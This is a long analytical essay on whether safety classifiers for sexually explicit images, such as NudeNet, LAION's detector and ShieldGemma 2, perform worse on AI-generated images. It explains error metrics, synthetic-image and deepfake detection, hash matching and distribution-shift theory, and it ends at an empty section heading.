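# Why moderation classifiers do worse on sexually explicit AI-generated images, and whether new detectors are needed

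## How image moderation classifiers work and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores an image by how likely it is to break a content rule. Social media platforms, image hosts and AI companies use classifiers because they handle far more images than people could review. One of the most common rules covers sexually explicit images, meaning pictures of nudity or sexual activity that a given policy restricts. Developers trained several well-known classifiers for this purpose between 2019 and 2022, mostly on photographs. Since then, many people have started using generators, which are AI models that make or alter images from a written description, and some use them to make explicit images. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers on real and generated images in *UnsafeBench* and concluded that developers should add generated images to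 the training data. A stronger claim is that the older classifiers need to be replaced.

Where a classifier runs matters to this argument. A platform can run one on every picture that a user uploads, and the share of generated images there depends on the platform. A company that offers a generator can check each picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks both the images a user supplies for editing and the finished result, and blocks either if it breaks policy. Here every finished picture is a generated one, so a weakness on generated images would do the most damage. Developers also run classifiers over training data before they build a generator at all. The documentation for NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* gives the reason: a generator that never meets unsafe material in training should not learn to produce it. ("NSFW", for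 "not safe for work", is the usual label for such content.)

### From pixels to a decision

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of people on a beach, and the platform runs the detector released in 2022 by LAION, a non-profit that publishes large open image datasets. Software first shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, which makes about 150,000 numbers. CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, turns these into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar embeddings.

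A much smaller network then turns the embedding into a single score. In NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, a version of the detector for filtering datasets, this network passes the embedding's 768 numbers through layers of 64, 512 and 256 numbers to produce one number, which a final function converts to a value between 0 and 1. According to LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), 1 means explicit. Unless someone has checked the scores against real cases, we can't assume that 70% of pictures scoring 0.7 are explicit.

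The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, above which the classifier flags the image. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) set the threshold at 0.7 for this detector in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. The beach photograph would therefore pass if it scored 0.2 and be flagged if it scored 0.8. The platform decides what to do with a flagged image, and might block it or send it to a human reviewer. A platform can also use two thresholds, for example blocking images that score above 0.95 and sending those between 0.7 and 0.95 to review.

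### Four designs

The most direct design is a single network trained on labelled pictures, as in the open-source tool NudeNet. Its developers showed the network many images marked as explicit or not and adjusted it until its output matched the labels, so everything it learned about pictures came from that one collection. For each image, it gives a probability of "safe" and one of "unsafe", according to notAI-tech's *NudeNet* documentation. The training images came from social media, image hosts and adult websites. The public dataset holds more than 700,000 of them, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's October 2025 analysis, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. Qu and colleagues give a lower figure, roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images, but in notAI-tech's notes, that number refers to a companion tool that locates body parts.

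To build its detector, LAION kept CLIP fixed and trained only the small network on top. This takes little computation because CLIP has already learned a general description of pictures, and the small network only has to learn to separate explicit pictures from acceptable ones. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that the team gathered training examples by searching an earlier LAION dataset for images whose embeddings lay close to keywords for five classes: neutral pictures, drawings, pornography, "sexy" pictures and hentai, which is explicit art in the style of Japanese comics. The team then added artwork from two other collections. An explicit web picture that CLIP placed far from those keywords would therefore not have entered the training set by this route.

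Stable Diffusion, an open generator, came with a filter that needs no training of its own. It also starts from a CLIP embedding, but it compares that embedding with a fixed list of concepts. The code in Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py* uses 17 concepts and three further "special care" concepts, which is why some accounts count 17 and others 20. Each concept has its own threshold for how close an image can come. If an image passes the threshold for any of the 17, the software replaces it with a black rectangle. A match with a special-care concept adds 0.01 to the other scores, which makes the filter slightly stricter but does not black out the image by itself. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the generator's documentation, natolambert wrote that the developers hid the concepts to discourage reverse-engineering and set the thresholds by hand.

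The newest design is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. The text contains the rule itself. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, built one with about 4 billion parameters. It receives the image, a written policy and the question whether the image violates that policy, and its answer must start with "Yes" or "No". To get an adjustable score out of this, the team compares how likely the model finds each word:

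score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood of the word. T controls how sharply the score changes with the difference between the two words' log likelihoods, and α pulls every score towards one half. With T at 1 and α at 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A model that assigns 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" produces a score of 0.75.

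With a written policy, a platform can change the rule without retraining the model. This is useful because a medical site may allow nudity that a children's service would block, and the other three designs have one definition of "explicit" built in. But models do not yet apply written policies reliably. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 265 images under changing policies and gave credit only when a model correctly changed its verdict on the same image. *ShieldGemma 2* scored 4.5 out of 100, though the test covers seven kinds of risk and Google tuned the model for only three. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6.

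Vision-language models are also slower. Song and colleagues timed *ShieldGemma 2* at 134 milliseconds an image, or about seven images a second. *LAION-5B* reports computing CLIP embeddings, which is most of the computation in LAION's detector, at 312 images a second on one graphics processor. The set-ups were different, so only the order of magnitude of the gap is meaningful, but the gap helps explain why small classifiers are still used.

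### Counting the errors

A classifier makes an error when it misses an explicit image or flags an acceptable one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 100 are explicit.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of explicit images that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are explicit, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.71 here. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a classifier that flags every image gets a low F1 when few images are explicit.

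Some developers report accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier gets right. LAION reported 96.1% for its detector on 3,000 hand-labelled images, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). Accuracy is a poor guide when explicit images are rare. The classifier in the table is 93.5% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

F1 has a limitation too, because it doesn't show whether a classifier mostly misses explicit images or wrongly flags harmless ones. On Google's own test of about 500 generated images for the sexual-content policy, *ShieldGemma 2* had a precision of 87.6%, a recall of 89.7% and an F1 of 88.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a lower F1 on the same test, 80.3%, and a lower precision, 68.3%, but it caught 97.7% of the explicit images. A service for children might prefer GPT-4o mini because it misses fewer of them.

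Precision also depends on how common explicit images are. Before LAION settled on the CLIP design, it trained a different network that flagged 96.45% of explicit images and 7.96% of acceptable ones. Three in five images in LAION's test set were explicit, so those rates imply a precision of about 95%. If the same network had the same rates on a platform where one upload in a hundred is explicit, its precision would be about 11%, and roughly eight of every nine flags would be mistakes. F1 can therefore differ between a set of photographs and a set of generated images just because one set contains a larger share of explicit images.

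A classifier's recall and false positive rate depend on its threshold and on the images it is tested on. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier catch more explicit images but also flag more acceptable ones. Leu and colleagues found that LAION's detector flagged one of 11,685 images without people, but 7.5% of acceptable web images of people. They could not measure recall because they lacked a properly labelled set of explicit images.

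Counting errors also requires deciding which images are explicit, and people disagree about that. Three *UnsafeBench* researchers labelled its images by hand, and their agreement across all kinds of unsafe content was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI instead used an AI grader and took the consensus of ten judgements for each image. By that standard, its monitor caught 598 of 685 violating images, a recall of 87.3% across all policy categories. If the grader and the monitor make the same mistakes, this recall figure will not reveal them.

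### The argument in five premises

With these measures in hand, the case for new detectors can be set out as follows.

1. Developers fitted the classifiers now in use mainly to photographs.
2. Generated explicit images differ from photographs in ways that matter to these classifiers.
3. The classifiers therefore make more errors on generated images.
4. Cheaper repairs, such as moving the threshold or retraining an existing classifier on new examples, do not suffice.
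5. The gains from a new detector exceed its costs.

Qu and colleagues defend something close to the first three, but they propose adding generated images to the training data, which need not mean building a new detector. Much of the disagreement is about the difference between those two remedies. A company could accept that its classifier does badly on generated images and still be right to spend an afternoon adjusting the threshold and do nothing more.

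Training history can only help explain a classifier's errors. A platform mostly needs to know whether errors rise on generated images, which a direct test can settle whatever the cause. A classifier trained on photographs might do well on generated images if explicit content looks much the same in both, and one trained on generated images might fail on the output of a newer generator. To act on the test results, the platform also needs to know which kind of error increased. If recall falls, explicit images get through and lowering the threshold may help, but if the false positive rate rises, lowering the threshold makes the problem worse.

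### Photographs in the training data

For NudeNet the first premise holds about as well as anyone could ask. Its dataset has been available for download since June 2019, three years before the public release of Stable Diffusion, so the output of modern generators cannot be in it. It does include drawings and hentai alongside the photographs. The tool has been influential in research: the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. In a closer look at 50 of them, 29 relied on the classifier or model. (The Centre also found nearly 680 images in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be abusive material involving minors, which says something about how little checking went into the collection.)

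LAION's detector also fits the premise, except that it had at least some training on nudity that does not look like a photograph. *LAION-5B* reports about 682,000 images across the five classes, and about a tenth of them are drawn (39,026 drawings and 28,134 hentai images). The web images came from a dataset that LAION published in 2021, again before generators were in wide use. It is less clear how much of this collection was used to train the final detector. Leu and colleagues put its training set at about 242,000 images and note that LAION never explained how it chose them. LAION itself warns that people did not check all the labels. The detector's age still matters because NVIDIA was still offering it in 2026 for filtering image datasets.

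Stable Diffusion's filter has no labelled training set, and its makers designed it for generated images from the start. Photographs influence it only through CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images that it kept private. CLIP certainly learned from many photographs, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what proportion of the images they made up. If the filter does badly on generated images, its choice of concepts and hand-set thresholds are likelier causes than CLIP's training on photographs.

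The concern that moderation classifiers have not been trained on generated images does not apply to two of them. Members of the *UnsafeBench* team trained MultiHeaded, a small CLIP-based classifier from an earlier project, on 800 images, all of them generated. For *ShieldGemma 2*, Google generated about 10,000 images for each of its three policies and added 120,000 pictures from the web, plus an unstated number of generated borderline cases designed to be hard to judge. Generated images are therefore at least a fifth of the total. Web pictures still outnumber them, so the training data may be mainly photographs, but it includes tens of thousands of generated images.

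It is harder to tell whether the first premise holds for commercial classifiers, because most companies do not disclose their training data. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes the monitor as a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies, but does not describe the images it was trained on. OpenAI described the same arrangement for the next version of the product in September 2026. A partial exception is the model card that OpenAI (2026) published that November for a classifier of child sexual abuse material, which has a section on dataset composition. For the systems that large platforms run on uploads, the first premise is mostly a guess. It is a reasonable guess for an old system that nobody has updated, but a poor one for a company that also sells an image generator and can make as many training images as it likes.

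## Explicit, AI-generated or unlawful: three separate questions about an image

People use the phrase "a detector for AI-generated explicit images" for at least three different tools: a model that judges whether a generated image is explicit, a model that judges whether an explicit image came from a generator, and a system for finding sexual images that are unlawful or that the person shown never agreed to. The five premises are about classifiers that judge explicitness. Improving those classifiers won't solve a platform's problem if its main difficulty is telling generated images from photographs or finding images shared without consent.

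Safety classifiers estimate whether an image is explicit, and synthetic-image detectors estimate whether AI made it, whatever it shows. There is no comparable model for judging whether an image is lawful or consensual. For that, platforms rely on hash matching, which finds copies of images that someone has already identified, and on reports, records and human review.

### Matching known images

Hash matching starts with images that people have already judged. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each image and stores only the hash. When a user uploads a picture, the software computes its hash and looks for it among the stored ones. A platform can therefore search for private or unlawful images without keeping copies of them.

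An ordinary file hash changes completely when a single pixel does, so it would miss a copy that a website had compressed. Perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate small changes. One common version, pHash, records a picture's broad pattern of light and dark as a string of bits, usually 64. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, used pHash to look for repeated pictures in a set of artworks and counted a distance of 4 or less as a near-duplicate. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also match more unrelated pictures.

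A match means only that the upload is nearly the same as a picture on the list. If someone misclassified that picture when adding it, every copy will be misclassified too. A picture that nobody has identified yet won't match anything, which is a serious limitation when a generator can produce a new one in seconds.

### Estimating whether AI made an image

Synthetic-image detectors look for traces that generators leave behind. Some older generators enlarged small images in a way that left faint repeating patterns, which show up as spikes when software breaks the picture down into coarse and fine detail. Thakur and colleagues also describe a method in which software adds noise to a picture and has a generator reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is very close to the original, the picture probably came from that generator or a similar one.

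A more direct method is to train a classifier on examples of both kinds. The five detectors that Thakur and colleagues built work much like LAION's detector for explicit images. A single trained layer takes the embedding x from a fixed network and computes

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and p is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that AI made the picture. The main difference from LAION's detector is that the team labelled its training pictures "human" or "AI" rather than by explicitness.

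However, labels don't guarantee that a detector learns the intended distinction. In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of cats and generated pictures of dogs. Its performance dropped sharply when they tested it on photographs of dogs and generated pictures of cats, because it had relied heavily on the difference between the animals. They then had the detector divide each picture into small patches and compare the patches' statistics with those of real photographs, which makes the subject matter less important. This version's performance stayed steady when they swapped the animals.

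Nudity could become the same kind of shortcut if nearly all the explicit pictures in a training set were photographs, because a detector might then treat nudity as a sign that a picture is real. There is some evidence of a related problem. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) found that some detectors trained on everyday scenes gave generated images lower scores when the content was sexual or otherwise harmful.

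### Why pixels do not show consent

If an adult sends an intimate photograph to a partner who later posts it without asking, the posted file may be identical to the one the adult sent. A model that takes only the pixels as input must then give both the same score, although the adult agreed to one use and not the other. No amount of training data changes this, because the pixels don't contain the relevant facts: who the picture shows, what that person agreed to and whether they have since changed their mind.

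Whether an image is unlawful depends on other facts, including where the people involved live and how old the person shown is. Consent alone doesn't determine it, because a sexual image of a child is abuse material whatever anyone agreed to, and a country's law may not cover every image of an adult that someone shares without permission.

People find these judgements hard even with a good deal of context. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined conversations on X in which users called on the chatbot Grok, sometimes to ask for sexualised pictures of real people. The researchers used an AI model to label 50,041 conversations, and gave human annotators the same text and, where available, the pictures from before and after the change. The annotators still disagreed over whether some images were intimate, and had trouble telling whether a picture showed a real person and whether both pictures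 showed the same one. One of the model's two labels was for what the user had asked Grok to do, which could not be determined from the finished picture alone.

### Four images compared

The table shows the answer each tool gives if it works correctly and the pictures are new, so no list contains them yet.

| Image | Safety classifier: is it explicit? | Synthetic-image detector: did AI make it? | Hash matching: is it a known image? | What none of the tools can establish |
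|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude photograph of a consenting adult | Yes | No | No | That the adult agreed to this use |
| Wholly generated nude adult | Yes | Yes | No | Whether the figure is meant to be a real person |
| Clothed photograph altered to appear nude | Yes | Partly | No | That the person shown did not agree |
| Generated nude in the style of a painting | Depends on the policy's treatment of art | Yes | No | Whether it is meant to be a real person |

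The safety classifier gives the same result for the photograph of the consenting adult and the altered photograph. Flagging both is correct, but a platform that allows consensual adult content still has to keep the first and remove the second. The synthetic-image detector separates the two if it works, but only because this consensual image happens to be a photograph. If the adult had retouched it with AI, the detector might flag both. If somebody had stolen the photograph before posting it, every answer in its row would stay the same.

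How the safety classifier should label the painting-style nude depends on whether the platform exempts art, and knowing that AI made the picture does not settle that. The synthetic-image detector has to distinguish the picture from a painting by a person. Researchers have measured how performance on this task changes when a new generator appears.

### When a new generator appears

Thakur and colleagues trained their five detectors on art by people and art from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. On other pictures from the same sources, the detectors caught between 92.9% and 99.7% of the generated art. The team then tested them, with the same thresholds, on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator with a different architecture. To keep the subject matter similar, they used software-written descriptions of 10,000 human artworks in ten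 styles as prompts.

Recall fell to between 41.9% and 56.8%, which means the detectors missed about half of the generated art. The false positive rate on human art stayed between 0.2% and 8.2%. Generated pictures in a realist style were the hardest to detect, with an average recall of 33.7%, while those in the style of Japanese woodblock prints were the easiest, at 75.8%.

The study is about art, so its numbers are not estimates for sexual images that look like photographs. The detectors were also simple, because the team trained only the last layer and didn't vary the training pictures by compressing or blurring them. Part of the loss also came from where the threshold was set. The best detector scored the generated picture higher in 96.6% of pairs of one generated and one human-made picture, so a lower threshold would have caught many more generated pictures. But a platform would need labelled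 examples from the new generator to know how far to lower it.

The problem extends beyond art. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on pictures from seven recent generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of generated pictures caught and the share of real ones accepted, so guessing scores 50%. Detectors that scored 91% to 96% on an older test scored 52% to 79% on the new pictures. Retraining greatly improved most of them. One rose from 56.0% to 92.8% after training on pictures from the generator Qwen-Image. Some of the test pictures came from a later version of Qwen-Image, so the improvement may be slightly larger than it would be on entirely unfamiliar generators.

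A synthetic-image detector depends on traces that can change from one generator to the next, while a safety classifier checks for nudity or sexual activity, whichever generator made the image. These results are therefore not evidence that safety classifiers fail on generated images.

### When AI alters only part of a photograph

The clothed photograph altered to appear nude harms a real person most clearly of the images in the table, and it is also hard for a synthetic-image detector to classify. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) encountered this problem in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request fake sexual images of real people. They collected 49,874 images and videos over 41 days in early 2026 and estimated that 55.8% of the sexual fakes they identified showed people who were not celebrities.

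The team sorted the images with three models in turn. A safety classifier removed pictures that were not explicit, such as the ordinary photographs that users attached to their requests. A commercial synthetic-image detector from Hive AI then marked 13,539 of the explicit images as generated. The team ran the rest through its own detector, built for photographs in which AI had removed the clothing. It flagged another 2,363, about 15% of the 15,902 fake images the team identified.

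Cui and colleagues describe the commercial detector as "not effective" on such photographs, because the face and background are authentic and only the clothed area has changed. They don't report how often it missed them, and the 2,363 images are a poor substitute for a miss rate. The team trained their own detector on 164 images and tested it on another 42, all of which it classified correctly. If half of those 42 were genuine photographs, the detector's false positive rate could still be as high as 13% at the 95% confidence level, so some of the 2,363 could be real photographs.

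The order of the models also matters, because an explicit image that the safety classifier misses never reaches the other two. If the safety classifier caught 90% of explicit fakes and the later stages caught 80% of what reached them, the whole system would catch 72%. A safety classifier that did badly on generated images would weaken a search for sexual deepfakes even if the other models were excellent.

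The three models did not measure consent. The team treated every explicit image they identified as AI-made as non-consensual, because the board exists mainly for exchanging such images. That assumption is sensible for this board, but on a website for adult digital art, the same method would count invented figures as real victims.

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors trained on wholly generated images on non-sexual photographs in which AI had filled in a region. When the region covered less than 5% of the picture, the detectors did about as well as guessing. Above 20%, they did substantially better. Replacing the clothes in a close portrait could easily change more than 20% of the picture, while doing so on a distant figure might change very little, so one miss rate would not describe all such images. The study can't fully separate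 the effect of an edit's size from that of the tool's quality, because the most advanced tools in it also made some of the smallest edits.

Retraining helps less with altered photographs than it does with new generators. Jiang and colleagues retrained detectors on wholly generated pictures, but their balanced accuracy was still only 52% to 63% on photographs with local edits, most of which removed or replaced an object. A detector for altered photographs probably needs altered photographs in its training data, as the 4chan team assumed when building theirs.

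General-purpose AI models do better than specialised detectors on some images that circulate online. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures, many of them from news stories and fact-checks, and 638 real photographs. Ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58.0% balanced accuracy. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79.2%, catching 60% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. But where both an altered picture and its original were available, most of the 24 models tested accepted both as real in 17 cases out of 20.

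Some of the general-purpose models' advantage came from captions, watermarks and knowledge of public events. When Yu and colleagues cropped posts to just the picture, the models' average recall fell by 12.8 percentage points. They may therefore not do as well on sexual deepfakes of private people. A model may be able to infer that two athletes never met at a particular match, but there is no public record for checking an altered photograph of somebody's classmate.

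### Which rules depend on an image's origin

A rule against all explicit images applies whether or not an image is AI-generated. A children's service that bans nudity has to remove a consenting adult's nude photograph as well as a generated nude figure. It needs a safety classifier that works on both, and a synthetic-image detector would not help it decide what to remove. If the service removed only images that both models flagged, it would miss more explicit images than if it used the classifier alone.

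A company that checks the output of its own generator doesn't need to estimate an image's origin either, because it already knows that AI made it. When a user asks for an edit, the company also has the original photograph and the written request. A clothed photograph together with a request to remove the clothes is much better evidence of a sexual deepfake than anything in the finished image. This doesn't prove a lack of consent, but the company can refuse such requests without finding out.

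Labelling rules depend on a picture's origin, whether or not it is explicit. A platform that promises to label AI-made pictures needs a synthetic-image detector or a reliable record of how each picture was made. It also has to decide how much AI involvement makes a picture AI-made. Yu and colleagues told their general-purpose models to count AI enhancement but not ordinary cropping or compression. A platform that used a different definition would get a different error rate from the same detector.

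Rules on sexual deepfakes may depend on whether AI made or altered the image. Cui and colleagues point to the Take It Down Act in the United States and recent legislation in the United Kingdom as early legal responses. If a platform's rule covers only images made or altered by AI, a moderator has to establish that the image is explicit, that AI made or altered it, that it shows a real person and that this person did not agree. Synthetic-image detectors help only with the second of these, and they are weak on altered photographs, which such a rule is mainly meant to cover. A platform can avoid this difficulty by banning any intimate image shared without consent, whether real or altered. The person shown can then report the image without proving that it is fake, and hash matching can find further copies.

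Origin matters most to a site that allows explicit photographs of adults but bans explicit generated images. Such a site needs to detect both explicit content and AI origin. It could train one model to give a single score for the combination, but two separate scores would be more useful, because a low combined score could mean either that the image didn't seem explicit or that it seemed to be a photograph. OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material keeps its signal for abuse material separate from its signal for AI origin. Separate scores would also let the site replace its synthetic-image detector when new generators appear without changing a safety classifier that still works.

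## Why a classifier trained on photographs can misjudge generated images

The second premise is that generated explicit images differ from photographs in ways that affect safety classifiers. The two kinds of image almost certainly differ, since Qu and colleagues measured more noise and complexity in generated images, and detectors trained on recent examples can usually distinguish them from photographs. Whether these differences affect a safety classifier depends on which features of a picture influence its score. A nude figure may be just as recognisable in a generated picture as in a photograph, in which case the classifier could do equally well on both.

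### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label, either explicit or acceptable. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each image occurs with each label. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift as any change in p(x, y) between two collections. Here, the two collections are the photographs a classifier learned from and the generated images it now receives.

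Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of images, while p(y|x), the label a given image should get, stays the same. For example, in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), researchers gave several generators the same captions and averaged the pixels of each one's pictures. Some generators consistently made darker pictures than others. A nude figure should get the same label in dim light, but a classifier trained on few dark pictures might give it too low a score.

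Label shift is a change in p(y), the share of images that are explicit, while p(x|y), what explicit and acceptable images each look like, stays the same. A generator's own safeguards can have roughly this effect. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) used prompts that tend to produce harmful or sexual images. NudeNet flagged nudity in 15.93% of the images from standard Stable Diffusion and in 5.26% of those from a version that steered away from such content.

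Pure label shift affects precision but not recall or the false positive rate. If the classifier's scores are true probabilities and the platform knows the new share, it can correct them with Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of explicit to acceptable images / old ratio)

Suppose half of the training images were explicit, and an image scores 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of the new images are explicit, the ratio of explicit to non-explicit images falls from 1 to 1/19. The score can be corrected without retraining by multiplying its odds by 1/19, which gives 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

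Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the rule for labelling images, so the same image can get a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A platform that allows nude paintings could cause a similar change by deciding that its exemption for art doesn't cover generated pictures in the style of paintings. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in artistic form, and they labelled such images by their content. Their test would therefore count some images as errors that a classifier had correctly allowed under a policy exempting art.

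*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift, because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the rule for labeling images. Adding generated images to the training set won't help if they are labeled under the old rule. Someone has to relabel them, or rewrite the policy if the classifier is a vision-language model that follows a written policy.

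These changes can be hard to tell apart. If a platform's classifier starts flagging 15% of uploads instead of 10%, users may be posting more explicit images, or harmless generated images may be getting higher scores. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, one cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift from data alone. In practice, people have to label a sample of the new images to find out which change occurred.

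### When a new threshold is enough

A made-up example shows how covariate shift can cause either a cheap problem or an expensive one. Suppose that a classifier's raw scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Explicit photographs have a mean score of 2 and acceptable photographs a mean of −1. The threshold is 0.5, halfway between them. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

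recall = Φ(explicit mean − threshold) = Φ(1.5) = 93%

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(threshold − acceptable mean) = 1 − Φ(1.5) = 7%

In case A, explicit and acceptable generated images both score 0.8 lower than photographs of the same type, so their means are 1.2 and −1.8. In case B, explicit images again score 0.8 lower, but acceptable ones score 0.5 higher, so the means are 1.2 and −0.5.

| Images | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
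|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.5 | 93% | 7% |
| Generated, case A | 0.5 | 76% | 1% |
| Generated, case A | −0.3 | 93% | 7% |
| Generated, case B | 0.5 | 76% | 16% |
| Generated, case B | −0.3 | 93% | 42% |
| Generated, case B | 1.0 | 58% | 7% |

In case A, the scores of explicit and acceptable images are as far apart as before, and a threshold of −0.3 restores both recall and the false positive rate. In case B, the distance between the means has shrunk from 3 to 1.7, so no threshold restores both. Restoring recall would mean flagging 42% of acceptable images, and restoring the false positive rate would mean missing 42% of explicit ones. Only case B is a loss of separation, meaning that the scores of the two groups overlap more than they did.

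At the old threshold, recall is 76% in both cases, so recall alone can't show whether a classifier needs a new threshold or new training. One way to find out is to measure how often a randomly chosen explicit image scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. This rate doesn't depend on the threshold. It is 98% for photographs and for case A, and 89% for case B.

Something like case A seems to have happened when *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested Q16, a CLIP-based classifier of harmful images trained on photographs. Q16 caught 39% of nude images from NudeNet's dataset but only 6% of those made by Stable Diffusion. Its false positive rate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, also fell, from 17% to under 1%. If the scores followed normal distributions as in the example, the distance between the means was about 0.7 standard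 deviations on the real images and 0.9 on the generated ones. That would mean Q16 separated the generated images no worse, but gave them lower harm scores overall.

Q16 was already a poor nudity classifier, and Qu and colleagues do not list sexual content among what it covers. It also caught only 23% of nude web images from LAION's data, so much of the drop appeared even without generated images. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a large fall in recall as proof that a classifier can no longer tell the two groups apart.

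### Knowing which images need the new threshold

Lowering the threshold in case A works only if the platform does it for generated images alone. Using −0.3 for all images would flag 24% of acceptable photographs instead of 7%. A company checking its own generator's output can easily apply a separate threshold, but a platform that receives uploads has to estimate which images are generated.

Off-the-shelf synthetic-image detectors perform poorly on images from recent generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them on pictures from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Twelve caught fewer than 12% of the generated pictures because they classified almost everything as real. The team then trained its own detector on 12,660 images, half of them from these generators. It caught 87.3% of the generated pictures in the test set and correctly classified 89.7% of the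 real ones.

If the platform used a detector that good to choose between the two thresholds, and the detector's mistakes were unrelated to the safety classifier's scores, recall on the case A images would be 91%, compared with 93% with perfect knowledge of their origin. The false positive rate on photographs would rise from 7% to about 8%. The real result would probably be worse. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes that routine cropping, resizing and recompression can substantially weaken these detectors, and uploaded pictures have often been through all three.

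### What theory says about the size of the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one collection of images to another. Apart from a term for sampling error, the limit is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, S is the collection of photographs it learned from, and T is the new collection of generated images. The classifier's error rates on S and T are ε_S(h) and ε_T(h).

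The other two terms depend on the family of classifiers that h belongs to, such as every possible setting of a small network on top of CLIP. The distance d(S, T) is based on how often two classifiers from the family disagree with each other on photographs and how often they disagree on generated images. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on photographs and on generated images that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

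If a classifier's error on photographs is 7%, the distance is 0.4 and λ is 5%, its error on generated images can be at most 7% + 20% + 5% = 32%, but it could also be 7% or lower.

This result gives only an upper limit on errors, so it can't establish that errors rise on generated images, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect failure. For example, every generated picture might have a small mark in one corner and otherwise look exactly like a photograph. If the family included a classifier that detects the mark and another that never flags anything, the two would disagree on every generated image and on no photographs. The distance would then be 2, and the limit would exceed 100%. Yet a safety classifier that ignored the corner would have the same error rate on generated images as on photographs.

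Real generated images may be a little like this. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of the distance by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart:

distance = 2 × (1 − sum of the two error rates)

The detector that Ding and colleagues built misjudged 12.7% of generated pictures and 10.3% of real ones, which gives a distance of 1.54 out of 2. This distance can't be used directly to calculate the limit, because it comes from ordinary pictures and a network unlike a safety classifier. But a similar distance would put the limit above 77%, which is too high to be of much use to a platform.

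The result is more useful as reassurance, because if all the terms on the right are small, errors on generated images must be small too. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both photographs and generated images, and a company would need separate classifiers or a more capable design. The platform that exempts paintings but not generated imitations of them would face a large λ if the two looked alike, because near-identical pictures would need opposite labels.

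### Texture and other shortcuts

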